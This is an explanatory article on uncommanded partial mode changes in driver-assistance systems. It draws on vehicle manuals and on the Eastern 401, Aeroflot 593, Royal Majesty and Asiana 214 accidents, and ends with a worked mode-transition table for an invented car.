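# Uncommanded Mode Transitions in Automated Vehicles: When One Function Drops Out and the Operator Is Barely Told

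## What counts as an uncommanded change to a partial mode

Many cars on sale can steer and control their speed at the same time while the driver supervises, usually through two separate functions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. One function can stop while the other continues, sometimes without the driver requesting it, and the only notice may be a small icon or a short tone. Researchers first described this problem in airliner cockpits, where autopilots had many such combinations of functions by the early 1990s.

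A driver is on a motorway with ACC and lane centring both on. A strip of tyre lies near the edge of the lane, and the driver turns the wheel a little to miss it. Lane centring stops, but ACC keeps holding the car's speed and its gap to the lorry in front. On the display, a steering-wheel icon changes from blue to grey, and perhaps a chime sounds. The driver only wanted to avoid the tyre, but now has to steer until lane centring is on again.

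Tesla documents almost exactly this sequence. According to *Autosteer*, a chapter of an older Model 3 manual, turning force on the wheel ("even a slight amount") cancels Autosteer, Tesla's name for lane centring, but leaves Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, its name for ACC, active. In some later cars the outcome depends on a setting. According to a March 2025 copy of Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, cruise control stays on after manual steering if the driver has set the system to start with a double click. The icon is easy to overlook. Tesla's *Autopilot Features* for the Model Y shows it in the top corner of the touchscreen, next to the gear indicator.

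The behaviour differs between Teslas. Tesla's *Autosteer* chapter for the Canadian Model S, in a copy of May 2026, also lists manual steering among the events that cancel Autosteer, but that car then slows by regenerative braking, as it does when a driver lifts off the accelerator. Which functions stay on after a driver nudges the wheel therefore depends on the model, software version and setting.

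### Functions, modes and levels

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode as a system's manner of behaviour. A complex machine has several components, each with its own modes, and they describe the machine's status at any moment as a vector of its active modes. For the car on the motorway, the vector is (ACC on, lane centring on) before the debris and (ACC on, lane centring off) afterwards. In driving, a mode is a state of the automation that determines which functions the machine performs and which the driver must perform. A partial mode is one in which the machine performs only some of the functions it performed before.

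A vehicle with *n* functions that can each be on or off could have up to 2<sup>n</sup> modes. Real cars have fewer because some functions depend on others. According to the 2026 Model S manual, Autosteer runs only with cruise control, and Navigate on Autosteer, which changes lanes and takes exits along the route, runs only with Autosteer. These three functions therefore give four modes instead of eight: none, cruise control alone, cruise control with Autosteer, and all three. A driver using all three can lose one, two or all of them.

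The levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International are a coarser description. At Level 1, the system supports either steering or speed. At Level 2, it supports both, and the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the driver need not supervise under set conditions but must be able to take over when prompted. The car that lost lane centring has dropped from Level 2 to Level 1.

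A drop from Level 3 to Level 2 is also a change to a partial mode, but it is less visible because the car steers and holds its speed exactly as before. The only change is that the driver is again responsible for watching the road.

### System-started and input-triggered transitions

An uncommanded transition is a mode change that the operator did not ask for. Either the system starts it, or the operator triggers it with an input meant for another purpose. Writers on cockpit automation make much the same distinction between indirect mode changes, in which the autopilot changes state without any action by the pilot, and unintended side effects, in which a single action by the pilot changes more than the pilot intended.

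System-started transitions happen because each function has its own operating conditions. Lane centring usually needs visible lane markings, while ACC can work without them. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), the Level 2 system in a car tested on a Swedish highway kept controlling speed when it could not detect the markings. Sensor problems can have the same effect if only one function needs the sensor. Most system-started disengagements of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, left ACC running.

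Only some of these conditions are predictable. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues went through the manuals of a Tesla Model S and separated "static" conditions, which have a fixed location or follow from the route (tunnels, tollbooths, a change of road type), from "dynamic" ones, which the car must sense from second to second or minute to minute, such as the visibility of the markings. The end of a mapped road is a static condition, so a car could in principle announce it well ahead. A worn lane line gives much less warning. Seppelt and colleagues also plotted the speed range of each function and found that the ranges overlapped but were not identical. The ranges also changed between software versions 7 and 8, so a driver who had learned one function's speed range could be wrong after an update.

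Navigate on Autosteer has a static condition, which is that the car must be on a controlled-access highway. When the car leaves the highway, Navigate on Autosteer stops and Autosteer continues. A chime sounds, and the display replaces the single blue line ahead of the car with two blue lines at the edges of the lane.

Input-triggered transitions mostly begin with an override, a driver input on the wheel or a pedal that takes precedence over the automation. Problems arise because an override may or may not switch the function off. In its 2026 manual, Tesla asks drivers to apply slight turning force to the wheel so that the car can detect their hands, and cautions that more force takes over the steering. A driver who turns the wheel too hard while trying to keep lane centring on can therefore cancel it.

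Pressing the accelerator also has different effects in different cars. In Kim and colleagues' test car, prolonged pressure on the pedal ended Level 2 driving and returned the car to manual. In the Model S, a driver can press it to exceed the lower speed that Autosteer imposes when it cannot detect the speed limit. Autosteer stays on, but the car will not brake for obstacles until the driver releases the pedal, so this too is a temporary partial mode.

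Whether a transition triggered by the driver's input is uncommanded depends on the driver's purpose. A driver who turns the wheel to cancel lane centring has given a command, even if the movement is identical to a swerve around debris. A vehicle's log may record the force on the wheel and the change of mode that followed, but it will not record the driver's intention, which has to be established from the circumstances or the driver's own account.

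### Who starts the transition and who has control afterwards

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) give the most developed classification in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*. They distinguish six driving states by who performs each of three tasks: speed control, steering and monitoring.

| Driving state | Speed control | Steering | Driver's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Constant |
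| 2.1 | Automation | Driver | Constant |
| 2.2 | Driver | Automation | Constant |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Constant |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Partial |
| 5 | Automation | Automation | None |

A transition is a change from one state to another. Lu and colleagues sort transitions of control into four types by who starts them and who is in control afterwards. *A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* presented an earlier version of the scheme. The driver starts the transition in two of the types. Switching ACC off on a quiet motorway puts the driver in control, and switching it on puts the automation in control. The automation starts the transition in the other two. A traffic-jam assistant that disengages after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds leaves the driver in control, while automatic emergency braking gives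 control to the automation. Lu and colleagues also distinguish optional from mandatory transitions, which divides each of the driver-started types in two and brings the total to six.

The scheme fits changes to a partial mode badly. It assumes, as Lu and colleagues state, that control always passes from one agent to the other, so naming the agent who has it afterwards is enough. This holds for a single task. After the swerve around the debris, however, the driver controls the steering and the automation controls the speed, so "who is in control?" has no single answer. If the lane markings had disappeared instead, the scheme would label the change "automation-initiated, driver in control", the same label it gives when a car drops every function at once.

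The table is more precise than the types because it distinguishes between a change from state 3 to state 2.1 and a change from state 3 to state 1. An older notation, which Lu and colleagues describe but do not adopt, also records both the starting and ending states. In that notation, DA<sub>i</sub>←HA means a driver-initiated change from highly automated to assisted driving.

It is also hard to say who started the transition. The scheme would most naturally class the swerve as a driver-started transition, and Lu and colleagues regard an agent who starts a transition and ends up in control as usually prepared for it. They allow that a driver may start one by accident, but a driver who does not know that anything has changed is not prepared. One could also argue that the automation started this transition, because its software cancels lane centring above a certain steering force. Lu and colleagues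 reason this way about the traffic-jam assistant, whose hands-off timer is a similar rule.

A more serious gap in the driving states concerns tasks that neither the driver nor the automation performs, which Lu and colleagues deliberately leave out. Suppose the driver passes the debris and relaxes their grip, still expecting the car to steer. The car is in its ACC-only mode, but it is not in state 2.1, because the driver steers in that state and no one is steering here. The mode determines what the driver must do, while the driving state describes what the driver actually does, and the two no longer match when the driver doesn't notice a transition.

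The driver and the automation do not always take turns. Lu and colleagues recognise a "dynamic" state in which both contribute to the same task at the same time. Autosteer may be closer to this state than its Level 2 classification suggests. Seppelt and colleagues point out that the driver had to keep hands on the wheel and supply some steering input for Autosteer to stay engaged, and they question whether it automates steering or only assists with it.

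Later terminology helps in part. In *When terminology hinders research* (2022), Maggi, Romano and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and found that researchers had hardly adopted the formal classifications, instead using "takeover" and "handover" in loose and conflicting senses. They redefine a takeover as the process by which one agent takes back control of "part or all" of the driving task, and a handover as the parallel process of giving it up. The phrase "part or all" lets these definitions cover partial modes. Their terms "initiator", the agent who requests a transition, and "receiver", the agent who gets the request, fit less well, because nobody requested anything in the debris case.

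A workable description treats each function separately, which preserves information that a single label for the whole vehicle would lose. For the swerve, it would record that steering passed from the automation to the driver while the automation kept control of speed, that a steering input made for another purpose triggered the change, and that an icon and possibly a chime notified the driver.

### Three neighbouring events

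In a full disengagement, every function stops. According to the Tesla manuals, opening a door, releasing the seat belt or pressing the brake causes this. The driver may still be surprised, but the car no longer holds its speed, which is hard to mistake for normal operation. In a partial mode, the remaining function keeps working, so part of the drive feels the same as before.

A transition is a change in what the machine does, so it differs from a takeover request, which is a signal to the driver. In the sequence that Maggi and colleagues describe for automated driving, the system issues the request, allows the driver a certain time, and switches off once it measures a clear steering or braking input, so the machine is still driving while the driver gets ready. In the debris example, lane centring has already stopped by the time the icon turns grey, and the icon does not tell the driver to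 act. A transition and a request can occur together, because some cars do tell the driver to act when they lose the ability to steer. Tesla's display, for example, tells the driver to take over immediately, and a chime sounds.

The last case to distinguish from an uncommanded transition is a failure that the system does not detect. Lane centring might follow an old line through roadworks and head for a barrier while its icon stays blue. The function performs badly, but the mode has not changed, so no indicator that depends on the mode could help. Lu and colleagues also distinguish faults that on-board diagnostics detect, which lead to an automation-started transition, from faults without warning, which leave the driver to diagnose the problem and step in. In an uncommanded transition, the software has registered the change, so a designer can choose how to announce it.

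### Mode awareness and mode confusion

Psychologists studied mode errors well before cars could steer themselves. The early work dealt mainly with devices such as word processors, in which the same key does different things in different modes, and a person who forgets which mode is active presses the wrong key. These devices changed mode only when the user changed it, and a user could make a mode error only by taking an action.

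Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that modern automation had made the problem harder. They studied how people supervise automated systems, especially in airliner cockpits. A cockpit mode could change because the pilot pressed something, because the aircraft reached a target the crew had programmed earlier, or because the system was protecting the aircraft from an unsafe condition. The same button could also activate different modes depending on the state of the system. A pilot could therefore go wrong by failing to step in after an unnoticed change. Sarter and Woods used "mode awareness" for the supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

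Kim and colleagues describe a driver's mode awareness as knowledge of the active system, its performance level and the tasks that remain with the driver. A driver who can read "ACC" on the display but does not realise that they now have to steer therefore knows the name of the mode but lacks the most important part of mode awareness.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. Rushby, Crow and Palmer treat it as a type of automation surprise, in which a system doesn't behave as its operator expects. The surprise can come long after the confusion begins. On a straight road, a car without lane centring may hold its lane for several seconds, and nothing contradicts the driver's mistaken belief until the car drifts or the road bends.

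Kim and colleagues extend "mode confusion" further to include drivers who identify the mode correctly but misunderstand what it does or what it requires of them. This broader definition reflects how messy real misunderstandings are, but it groups together problems that need different remedies. A clearer icon may help a driver who thinks lane centring is still on, but it will do little for one who knows the car is at Level 2 and believes Level 2 needs no supervision.

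## What aircraft and ship accidents show about losing one function

Four accidents between 1972 and 2013, three in aircraft and one on a ship, show what can happen when automation loses one function. An airliner's autopilot stopped holding altitude near Miami, and another's stopped controlling roll over Siberia. A cruise ship's autopilot kept steering by a position that was no longer accurate. At San Francisco, an airliner's automatic throttle stopped controlling speed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined all but the Siberian crash.

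### Eastern Air Lines 401: the autopilot stops holding altitude

On 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they investigated. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Six minutes later the aircraft flew into the swamp. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two died later of their injuries. Investigators found that both bulbs in the nose-wheel light had burned out and that nothing else was wrong with the aircraft.

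According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the autopilot had two main modes. In command operation, it followed a heading, pitch or navigation input the pilots had selected. In control wheel steering, its basic mode, it only kept the aircraft's attitude steady, and a pilot changed that attitude with light pressure on the control wheel. Altitude hold could run with either mode. A pilot could override altitude hold by pushing or pulling on the wheel, and on one of the two autopilot computers 15 pounds of force was enough to disengage it. The autopilot then kept the nose at whatever angle the pilot had left it, and a light push would change that angle again. Its control of heading was unaffected.

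The loss of altitude hold was hard to see. A sideways force on the wheel made the autopilot's engagement lever drop back to the control-wheel-steering position, but a forward or backward force that released altitude hold left the lever where it was, so the "CMD DISC" warning did not have to appear. The crew could catch the change only by noticing that a light on the panel below the windscreen had gone out or that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from each pilot's display.

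The displays could also disagree, because the two computers had different thresholds. Computer A released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and computer B at 20. Five months earlier, Lockheed had issued an optional bulletin to lower computer B's threshold to 15. With autopilot A flying, a push of 17 pounds would have released altitude hold in computer A but not in computer B. The captain's "ALT" would have gone out, but the first officer's "ALT" and the light below the windscreen would have stayed on, even though the autopilot was no longer holding the altitude.

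The Board concluded that this mismatch was not critical because it believed the first officer had engaged autopilot B. With B engaged, any push strong enough to release altitude hold would have cleared both displays. The investigators could not tell from the flight recorder which autopilot was on, so they inferred B from other pilots' testimony about normal practice. The conclusion is therefore likely but not certain.

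The recorder registered a small downward jolt 288 seconds before impact, enough to start a descent of 200 feet per minute. The Board thought it conceivable that the captain had accidentally pushed the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. The aircraft lost 100 feet before a pitch-up input stopped the descent about 30 seconds later. Whoever made that input apparently corrected the height without realizing that altitude hold was off. Air traffic control had just asked for a new heading, and the autopilot correctly turned the aircraft onto it and held it. The crew were busy with a jammed light fitting, and the autopilot must have seemed to them to be working.

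About two minutes later the pilots began reducing thrust, probably on purpose and probably while watching only the airspeed. The autopilot would have raised the nose to compensate if altitude hold had been on, but it was off, so the aircraft sank. A half-second chord sounded 94 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was 250 feet below the selected altitude, and nobody mentioned it. An amber light should also have flashed, but Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed it below 2,500 feet. Altitude hold had been off for 4 minutes and 41 seconds when the first officer said, seven seconds before impact, "We did something to the altitude."

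The NTSB attributed the probable cause entirely to the crew, who failed to watch their instruments because they were preoccupied with the landing-gear light. In its detailed findings, however, the Board also said that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Eastern's procedures forbade pilots to fly in that mode, which the Board thought might have limited their ability to understand it, but it still judged the training programme adequate. During the investigation, the Board also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to have the amber light work at every height on Eastern's aircraft.

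### Aeroflot 593: the autopilot stops controlling roll

Of the four accidents, the crash of Aeroflot 593 in March 1994 had the trigger most like a driver turning a steering wheel. The following account is commonly repeated but less well established than the American reconstructions of the other three. An Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong on autopilot when the captain let his children sit at the controls. His teenage son turned the control wheel and kept pushing against the autopilot. The sustained force disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, while its other functions stayed on.

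Most accounts mention an indicator light but no sound. The pilots had learned to fly on Soviet aircraft, which gave audible warnings, and they did not react to the light. The aircraft banked slowly to the right, and the occupants noticed the turn before they knew why it was happening. The autopilot was still controlling altitude. Because a banked wing produces less upward lift, it raised the nose to hold altitude, and the aircraft lost speed until it stalled. The crew did not recover in time, and all 75 people on board died.

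In the Eastern crash, the autopilot's remaining functions mostly gave the crew false reassurance. Here, one of them added to the danger, because holding altitude is safe only if something is also controlling the bank. Most accounts say the investigation faulted the captain for letting his son fly, but also cited the lack of a clear warning and the lack of information about the partial disconnection in the crew's manual and training.

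### Royal Majesty: the autopilot loses its position source

No operator action caused the transition on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver and steered along a planned track, correcting for wind, current and sea. According to NTSB (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. Dead reckoning estimates a position from the last known one and the heading and speed since then, so it doesn't account for sideways drift.

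The receiver had detected the problem and set status bits marking its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's programmers had not made it check for them. The autopilot kept steering, and the estimated position followed the planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship west-south-west. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, according to the RVS Group (2003) at the University of Bielefeld. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that it was then about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. Nobody was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The change had gone unnoticed for about 33.5 hours, while the error grew by only about half a mile an hour.

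The signal on the bridge was slight. BoatTEST's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* describes a brief alarm and a small "DR" on the receiver. The article is unreliable in places (it refers to the "loss of vessel"), but "DR" fits the mode that the investigators identified. The receiver could also show "SOL", short for "solution". According to NTSB (1995), "SOL" meant that the satellite solution was invalid or unavailable, though an officer could easily take it to mean that the receiver had a solution.

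Two other alarms might have caught the drift. The autopilot's off-track alarm, set at 200 metres, relied on the same faulty position that the autopilot was steering along the track, so it had no deviation to detect. The depth alarm did not depend on GPS, but the RVS Group noted that the crew had left it at 0 metres instead of the usual 3. The draft analysis of the accident by Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) also lists a Loran-C receiver on the bridge, which calculated position from the radio signals of stations on land. Comparing its position with the GPS display should have exposed the error.

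The Board blamed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system. It also named weak international standards for training watch officers and for designing, installing and testing integrated bridge systems as contributing factors (NTSB, 1997). Design was therefore a much larger part of the findings than in 1973.

The *Royal Majesty* case resembles a car dropping from Level 3 to Level 2, where only the operator's job changes. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, someone had to start checking the ship's position by other means, but nobody on the bridge knew this.

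### Asiana 214: the autothrottle stops controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set on the panel. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That movement put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine thrust to maintain a selected speed, into a mode called HOLD.

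*Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by Cox, the Board's operational factors investigator on the accident, explains that in HOLD the autothrottle's motors disengage and the engines give whatever thrust the pilot has set with the levers. Boeing introduced the mode so that a pilot could adjust thrust briefly without switching the autothrottle off. The pilot of flight 214 wanted less thrust so that the aircraft would descend, but he did not mean to give up automatic speed control. All three pilots in the cockpit later told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed.

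This accident fits the definition of a partial mode less neatly than the others. The pilot had switched off the autopilot himself, which left only the guidance symbols on one pilot's display and an autothrottle that was engaged but no longer controlling speed. Both pilots' displays showed the word HOLD in green. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of remarks by William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, the mode annunciation lasted ten seconds and the other pilots missed it.

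If the autothrottle is off and the speed falls too low, it can switch itself back on, which pilots call "wake-up". At the flap setting that Cox described, this happens once the speed has been 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. Wake-up does not work in HOLD. An article from Informa Markets pointed out that a fully disconnected autothrottle would therefore have protected the crew against low speed, but one still connected in HOLD did not. Bramble, in ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, estimated that a working autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which "might have prevented the accident".

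The crew also came close to restoring speed control without knowing it. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display the guidance symbols, and then turning one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), this never happened. Boeing's 777 operating and training manuals did not mention the reset, according to the NTSB investigators' presentation slides.

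The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. By coincidence, it passed 500 feet at almost exactly the right speed and close to the right path. A pilot who checked only those two values would have found nothing wrong, although the approach was unstable: thrust was at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute when it needed only about 700. The pilots advanced the levers 28 seconds after the speed dropped below the selected 137 knots. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but it was designed for cruising flight and gave too little warning near the ground.

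The pilot's inexperience alone does not explain why the crew missed the change. He had flown the 777 for only 33 hours according to the aviation news outlet AIN in *Asiana 214*, or 43 according to ABC7 News, but the pilot supervising him had 3,200 hours on the type and missed it too. Many of the 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know about the exception. Cox added that one Asiana instructor had encountered it and taught it to his students, including the pilot of flight 214, but that the information never reached the airline's manuals. According to Informa Markets' article, the ground instructor for the pilot's class did not understand the exception, though the two accounts may refer to different instructors. If Cox is right, the pilot missed the change even though he had been taught about the exception.

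The NTSB identified the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were non-standard communication between the pilots, gaps in the flying pilot's training, weak supervision and fatigue.

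The parties disagreed about how much the design contributed to the accident. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued, KQED reported, that the autothrottle should have kept protecting speed in HOLD and that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Board member Robert Sumwalt focused on the documentation, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quoted him as saying, "Nowhere in the documentation is it clear." According to AIN, Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. That long service record shows that crews can usually cope with the design, but interviews with other 777 pilots suggest that many did not understand it.

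Cox's stronger point was that the crew should have added thrust whatever the autothrottle was doing. That is a fair standard for pilots who could see the runway on a clear day. But the NTSB also sought changes well beyond the crew's conduct. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls airspeed, require better training on the autothrottle's modes, and have a panel develop requirements for a low-energy alert suited to the phase of flight.

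### The four accidents compared

| | Eastern 401 | Aeroflot 593 | *Royal Majesty* | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode before | Autopilot holding altitude and heading (inferred) | Autopilot flying the aircraft | Autopilot following a track by GPS | Autothrottle on; pilot had just disconnected the autopilot |
| Trigger | Push on the control wheel, probably accidental | Sustained force on the control wheel | Loose antenna cable | Pilot moved thrust levers to idle |
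| What stopped | Altitude hold | Control of the ailerons | Correction for wind, current and sea | Control of airspeed |
| What continued | Attitude and heading control | Other autopilot functions, including altitude | Steering along the track | Autothrottle engaged in name; one flight director |
| Signal | A light and "ALT" went out | A light, by most accounts | Small "DR"; reportedly a brief alarm | "HOLD" in green |
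| Time unnoticed | 4 min 41 s | Until the aircraft was turning | About 33.5 hours | About 70 s at idle; no pilot noticed HOLD |
| Outcome | 101 deaths | 75 deaths | Grounding, about $7 million | 3 deaths |
| Cause: crew | Failure to monitor instruments | Captain let his son fly | Overreliance on automation | Descent, monitoring and late go-around |
| Cause: design and training | None in the probable cause | Warning, manual and training, as generally reported | Bridge design, training and standards | Complex, poorly documented automation; training |

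In most of these cases the machine had registered its own change of mode and displayed something about it. The trouble lay in how little it displayed, and in how normal everything else looked. Cockpit researchers went on to develop formal methods for finding such transitions before an accident does, but a few questions drawn from the table already cover a good deal of ground in a car:

1. Which functions stop, and which continue? For each one that continues, is it still safe without the others? Altitude hold was not safe on Aeroflot 593 once the autopilot had stopped controlling the bank.
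2. Which inputs can set off the change, and how strong or how long must they be? The answer should cover inputs that operators make for other reasons, such as leaning on a wheel or reducing thrust. It should also cover differences between units of the same model, since Eastern's aircraft had two thresholds in one cockpit.
3. Does any lever, switch or label stay as it was? On the L-1011, the engagement lever still pointed to the old setting.
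4. What new signal appears, for how long, and does anything suppress it? An icon that goes out is weaker evidence of a change than one that comes on.
5. Does every display and every connected system receive the change? The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver had registered the loss of GPS, and the autopilot had not.
6. Which safety functions still work in the partial mode? Designers should test this directly, because an alarm may depend on the very function that has stopped, and a protection that works with the system off may not work with it half on.
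7. If the operator misses the signal, what will they notice next, and when? A drift of half a mile an hour gives a watch officer little to notice.
8. Has the operator met this mode before, in training or in ordinary use? Eastern's procedures kept its pilots out of the mode in which they crashed.
9. What restores the lost function, and could the operator believe they have restored it when they have not?

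### Where the comparison with drivers fails

Training is the most obvious difference between pilots and drivers. The captain of Eastern 401 had eight days of ground school on the L-1011, simulator and flight checks, and 280 hours on the type. A driver may have had only the owner's manual. If professionals with that preparation missed the signals, one would expect drivers to do worse. But drivers may have an advantage in practice, because they can lose lane centring several times on one winding road and learn from it, whereas Eastern's pilots hardly ever flew in control wheel steering. Pilots also learn a great deal from experience. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of the participating pilots did not feel fully comfortable with the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. Frequent exposure could teach drivers what a grey icon means or teach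 them to ignore it, and we cannot tell which from aircraft accidents.

A driver is also usually alone in supervising the car. Eastern 401 had three crew members and a maintenance specialist in the cockpit, and Asiana 214 had three pilots, so several people had a chance to catch each error. They missed the errors partly because they were working as a crew. On Eastern 401, nobody had clearly taken responsibility for watching the flight path while the others dealt with the light. A lone driver cannot leave that job to a colleague, though a driver who trusts the car too much makes a similar mistake.

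Whether operators notice a lost function also depends on what they can see outside. Eastern 401 crashed on a moonless night in a dark swamp, where the crew could not see the ground approaching, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* could not see a current. A driver has the advantage of being able to see the car leave its lane, but only when looking ahead, and the Asiana crew missed their low speed and path on a clear day with the runway in front of them.

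These four cases are also known only because they ended badly. Crews may have released altitude hold by accident many times, noticed within seconds and carried on, and accident reports would not include those flights. The accidents can therefore show how a transition goes unnoticed, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Time is the hardest difference between aircraft and cars to allow for. Eastern's crew had more than four minutes when a glance at an altimeter might have saved the aircraft, and Asiana's had 28 seconds after the speed fell below its target. A car that has lost lane centring may leave its lane within a few seconds. An alert ten seconds after the change might well have saved Eastern 401, but it would come too late for a car on a motorway bend.

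## How to list a vehicle's modes and the transitions between them

The most direct way to find uncommanded transitions is to make a transition table, which lists every mode a vehicle can be in and every event that can move it to another. Much of this information is in the owner's manual, usually scattered over several chapters, and a test drive supplies the rest. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a study for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) used the manual of a BMW 740d, a car with driving modes up to Level 3, to draw a diagram of its modes. They then drove around Düsseldorf to settle the transitions that the manual had left unclear.

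### The procedure

1. List the functions and note which ones depend on others. On the BMW, steering support runs only with Distance Control, the car's version of ACC, and the hands-free mode runs only with steering support. Some dependencies are easy to miss. Steering support also requires the front collision warning to be active, so a driver who turns that warning off in a menu may lose the steering as well.

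2. List the states each function can take. Most functions need three. A function is *on* when it is working, *off* when the driver has to start it again, and *suppressed* when it has stopped working but will resume by itself. Some cars need more. After five minutes at a standstill with Autosteer active, a Tesla Model 3 enters a HOLD state and will not move off until the driver taps the accelerator.

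3. List the events that can change a state. Each operating condition in the manual yields an event, namely the moment when the condition stops being true. BMW's manual gives more than 30 conditions for Personal Pilot, its Level 3 system, including a dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washer fluid to clean the sensors and a driver without gloves. Then go through every control the driver can touch, because the wheel and pedals are not the only ones that matter. On the Model 3, switching the headlights off makes Autosteer abort.

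4. For every combination of mode and event, record the new mode, who triggered the change, what stops, what continues, what signal the driver gets and how the lost function returns. Enter "unknown" where the manual gives no answer. In Tesla's Irish manual for the Model 3, for example, a chime and the message "Self-Driving is Aborting" mean that the car cannot steer, but the chapter leaves open whether cruise control carries on.

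5. Drive the car to fill in the unknown entries and check the important ones. For each test, van der Ploeg and colleagues had a sheet with columns for the starting mode, the expected final mode, any variation, the time and the tester's comments.

The last step is worth doing even with a good manual. BMW's manual describes the hands-free mode as "automatically offered" once its conditions are met, and the team assumed that the car would switch to it by itself. On the road, the display showed that the mode was ready, but the car switched only when the driver let go of the wheel. The manual says green lights in the steering wheel rim show when steering support or the hands-free mode is active. The team had enabled these lights in the settings, but they stayed dark in both modes, so a table copied from the manual would have listed a signal that this car never gave.

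### A worked example

This example uses an invented Level 2 car with two functions, ACC and lane centring. Lane centring works only on roads in the car's map and only while ACC is on or suppressed. A steering icon is green while the car steers and grey otherwise. A start button switches on every function whose conditions are met. The first table covers the five events when both functions are on.

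| Event | Who triggers it | What stops | What continues | Signal | How it returns | Uncommanded partial transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings lost | System | Lane centring (suppressed) | ACC | Steering icon turns grey | By itself, when the markings reappear | Yes |
| Steering torque above threshold | Driver | Lane centring (off) | ACC | Steering icon turns grey; chime | Driver presses the start button | Yes, unless the driver meant to cancel lane centring |
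| Brake pressed | Driver | Both functions (off) | Nothing | Both icons disappear; chime | Driver presses the start button | No, because everything stops |
| Accelerator held | Driver | ACC (suppressed), including braking for the vehicle ahead | Lane centring | Speed icon turns grey | By itself, when the driver releases the pedal | Yes, if the driver still expects the car to brake |
| Mapped road ends | System | Lane centring (off) | ACC | Steering icon turns grey; message and chime | Driver presses the start button on a mapped road | Yes |

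These five rows cover only one starting mode. Two functions with three states each give nine combinations, but lane centring needs ACC, so it cannot be on or suppressed while ACC is off. That rules out two combinations and leaves seven modes. The full table shows where each event leads from each mode, with the state of ACC first and the state of lane centring second. "U" marks an uncommanded transition that the system starts and that leaves at least one function on or suppressed. "U?" marks a transition that the driver's input triggers, which is uncommanded if the driver meant to do something else.

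| Starting mode (ACC, lane centring) | Markings lost | Steering torque | Brake | Accelerator held | Mapped road ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, on | On, suppressed (U) | On, off (U?) | Off, off | Suppressed, on (U?) | On, off (U) |
| On, suppressed | No change | On, off (U?) | Off, off | Suppressed, suppressed (U?) | On, off (U) |
| On, off | No change | No change | Off, off | Suppressed, off (U?) | No change |
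| Suppressed, on | Suppressed, suppressed (U) | Suppressed, off (U?) | Off, off | No change | Suppressed, off (U) |
| Suppressed, suppressed | No change | Suppressed, off (U?) | Off, off | No change | Suppressed, off (U) |
| Suppressed, off | No change | No change | Off, off | No change | No change |
| Off, off | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Of the 35 entries, 13 are possible uncommanded transitions, and the system starts six of those. An analyst who looked only at the first row would find four. One in the second row is easy to overlook. When the markings disappear, the driver has to steer, and steering firmly enough switches lane centring from suppressed to off. It then stays off when the markings return, even though the driver did what the situation required.

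A real table needs more columns, because the map, the weather and the driver's attention all produce events. It also needs the events that restore functions, which in the invented car are the markings reappearing, the driver releasing the accelerator and the driver pressing the start button.

### Current products

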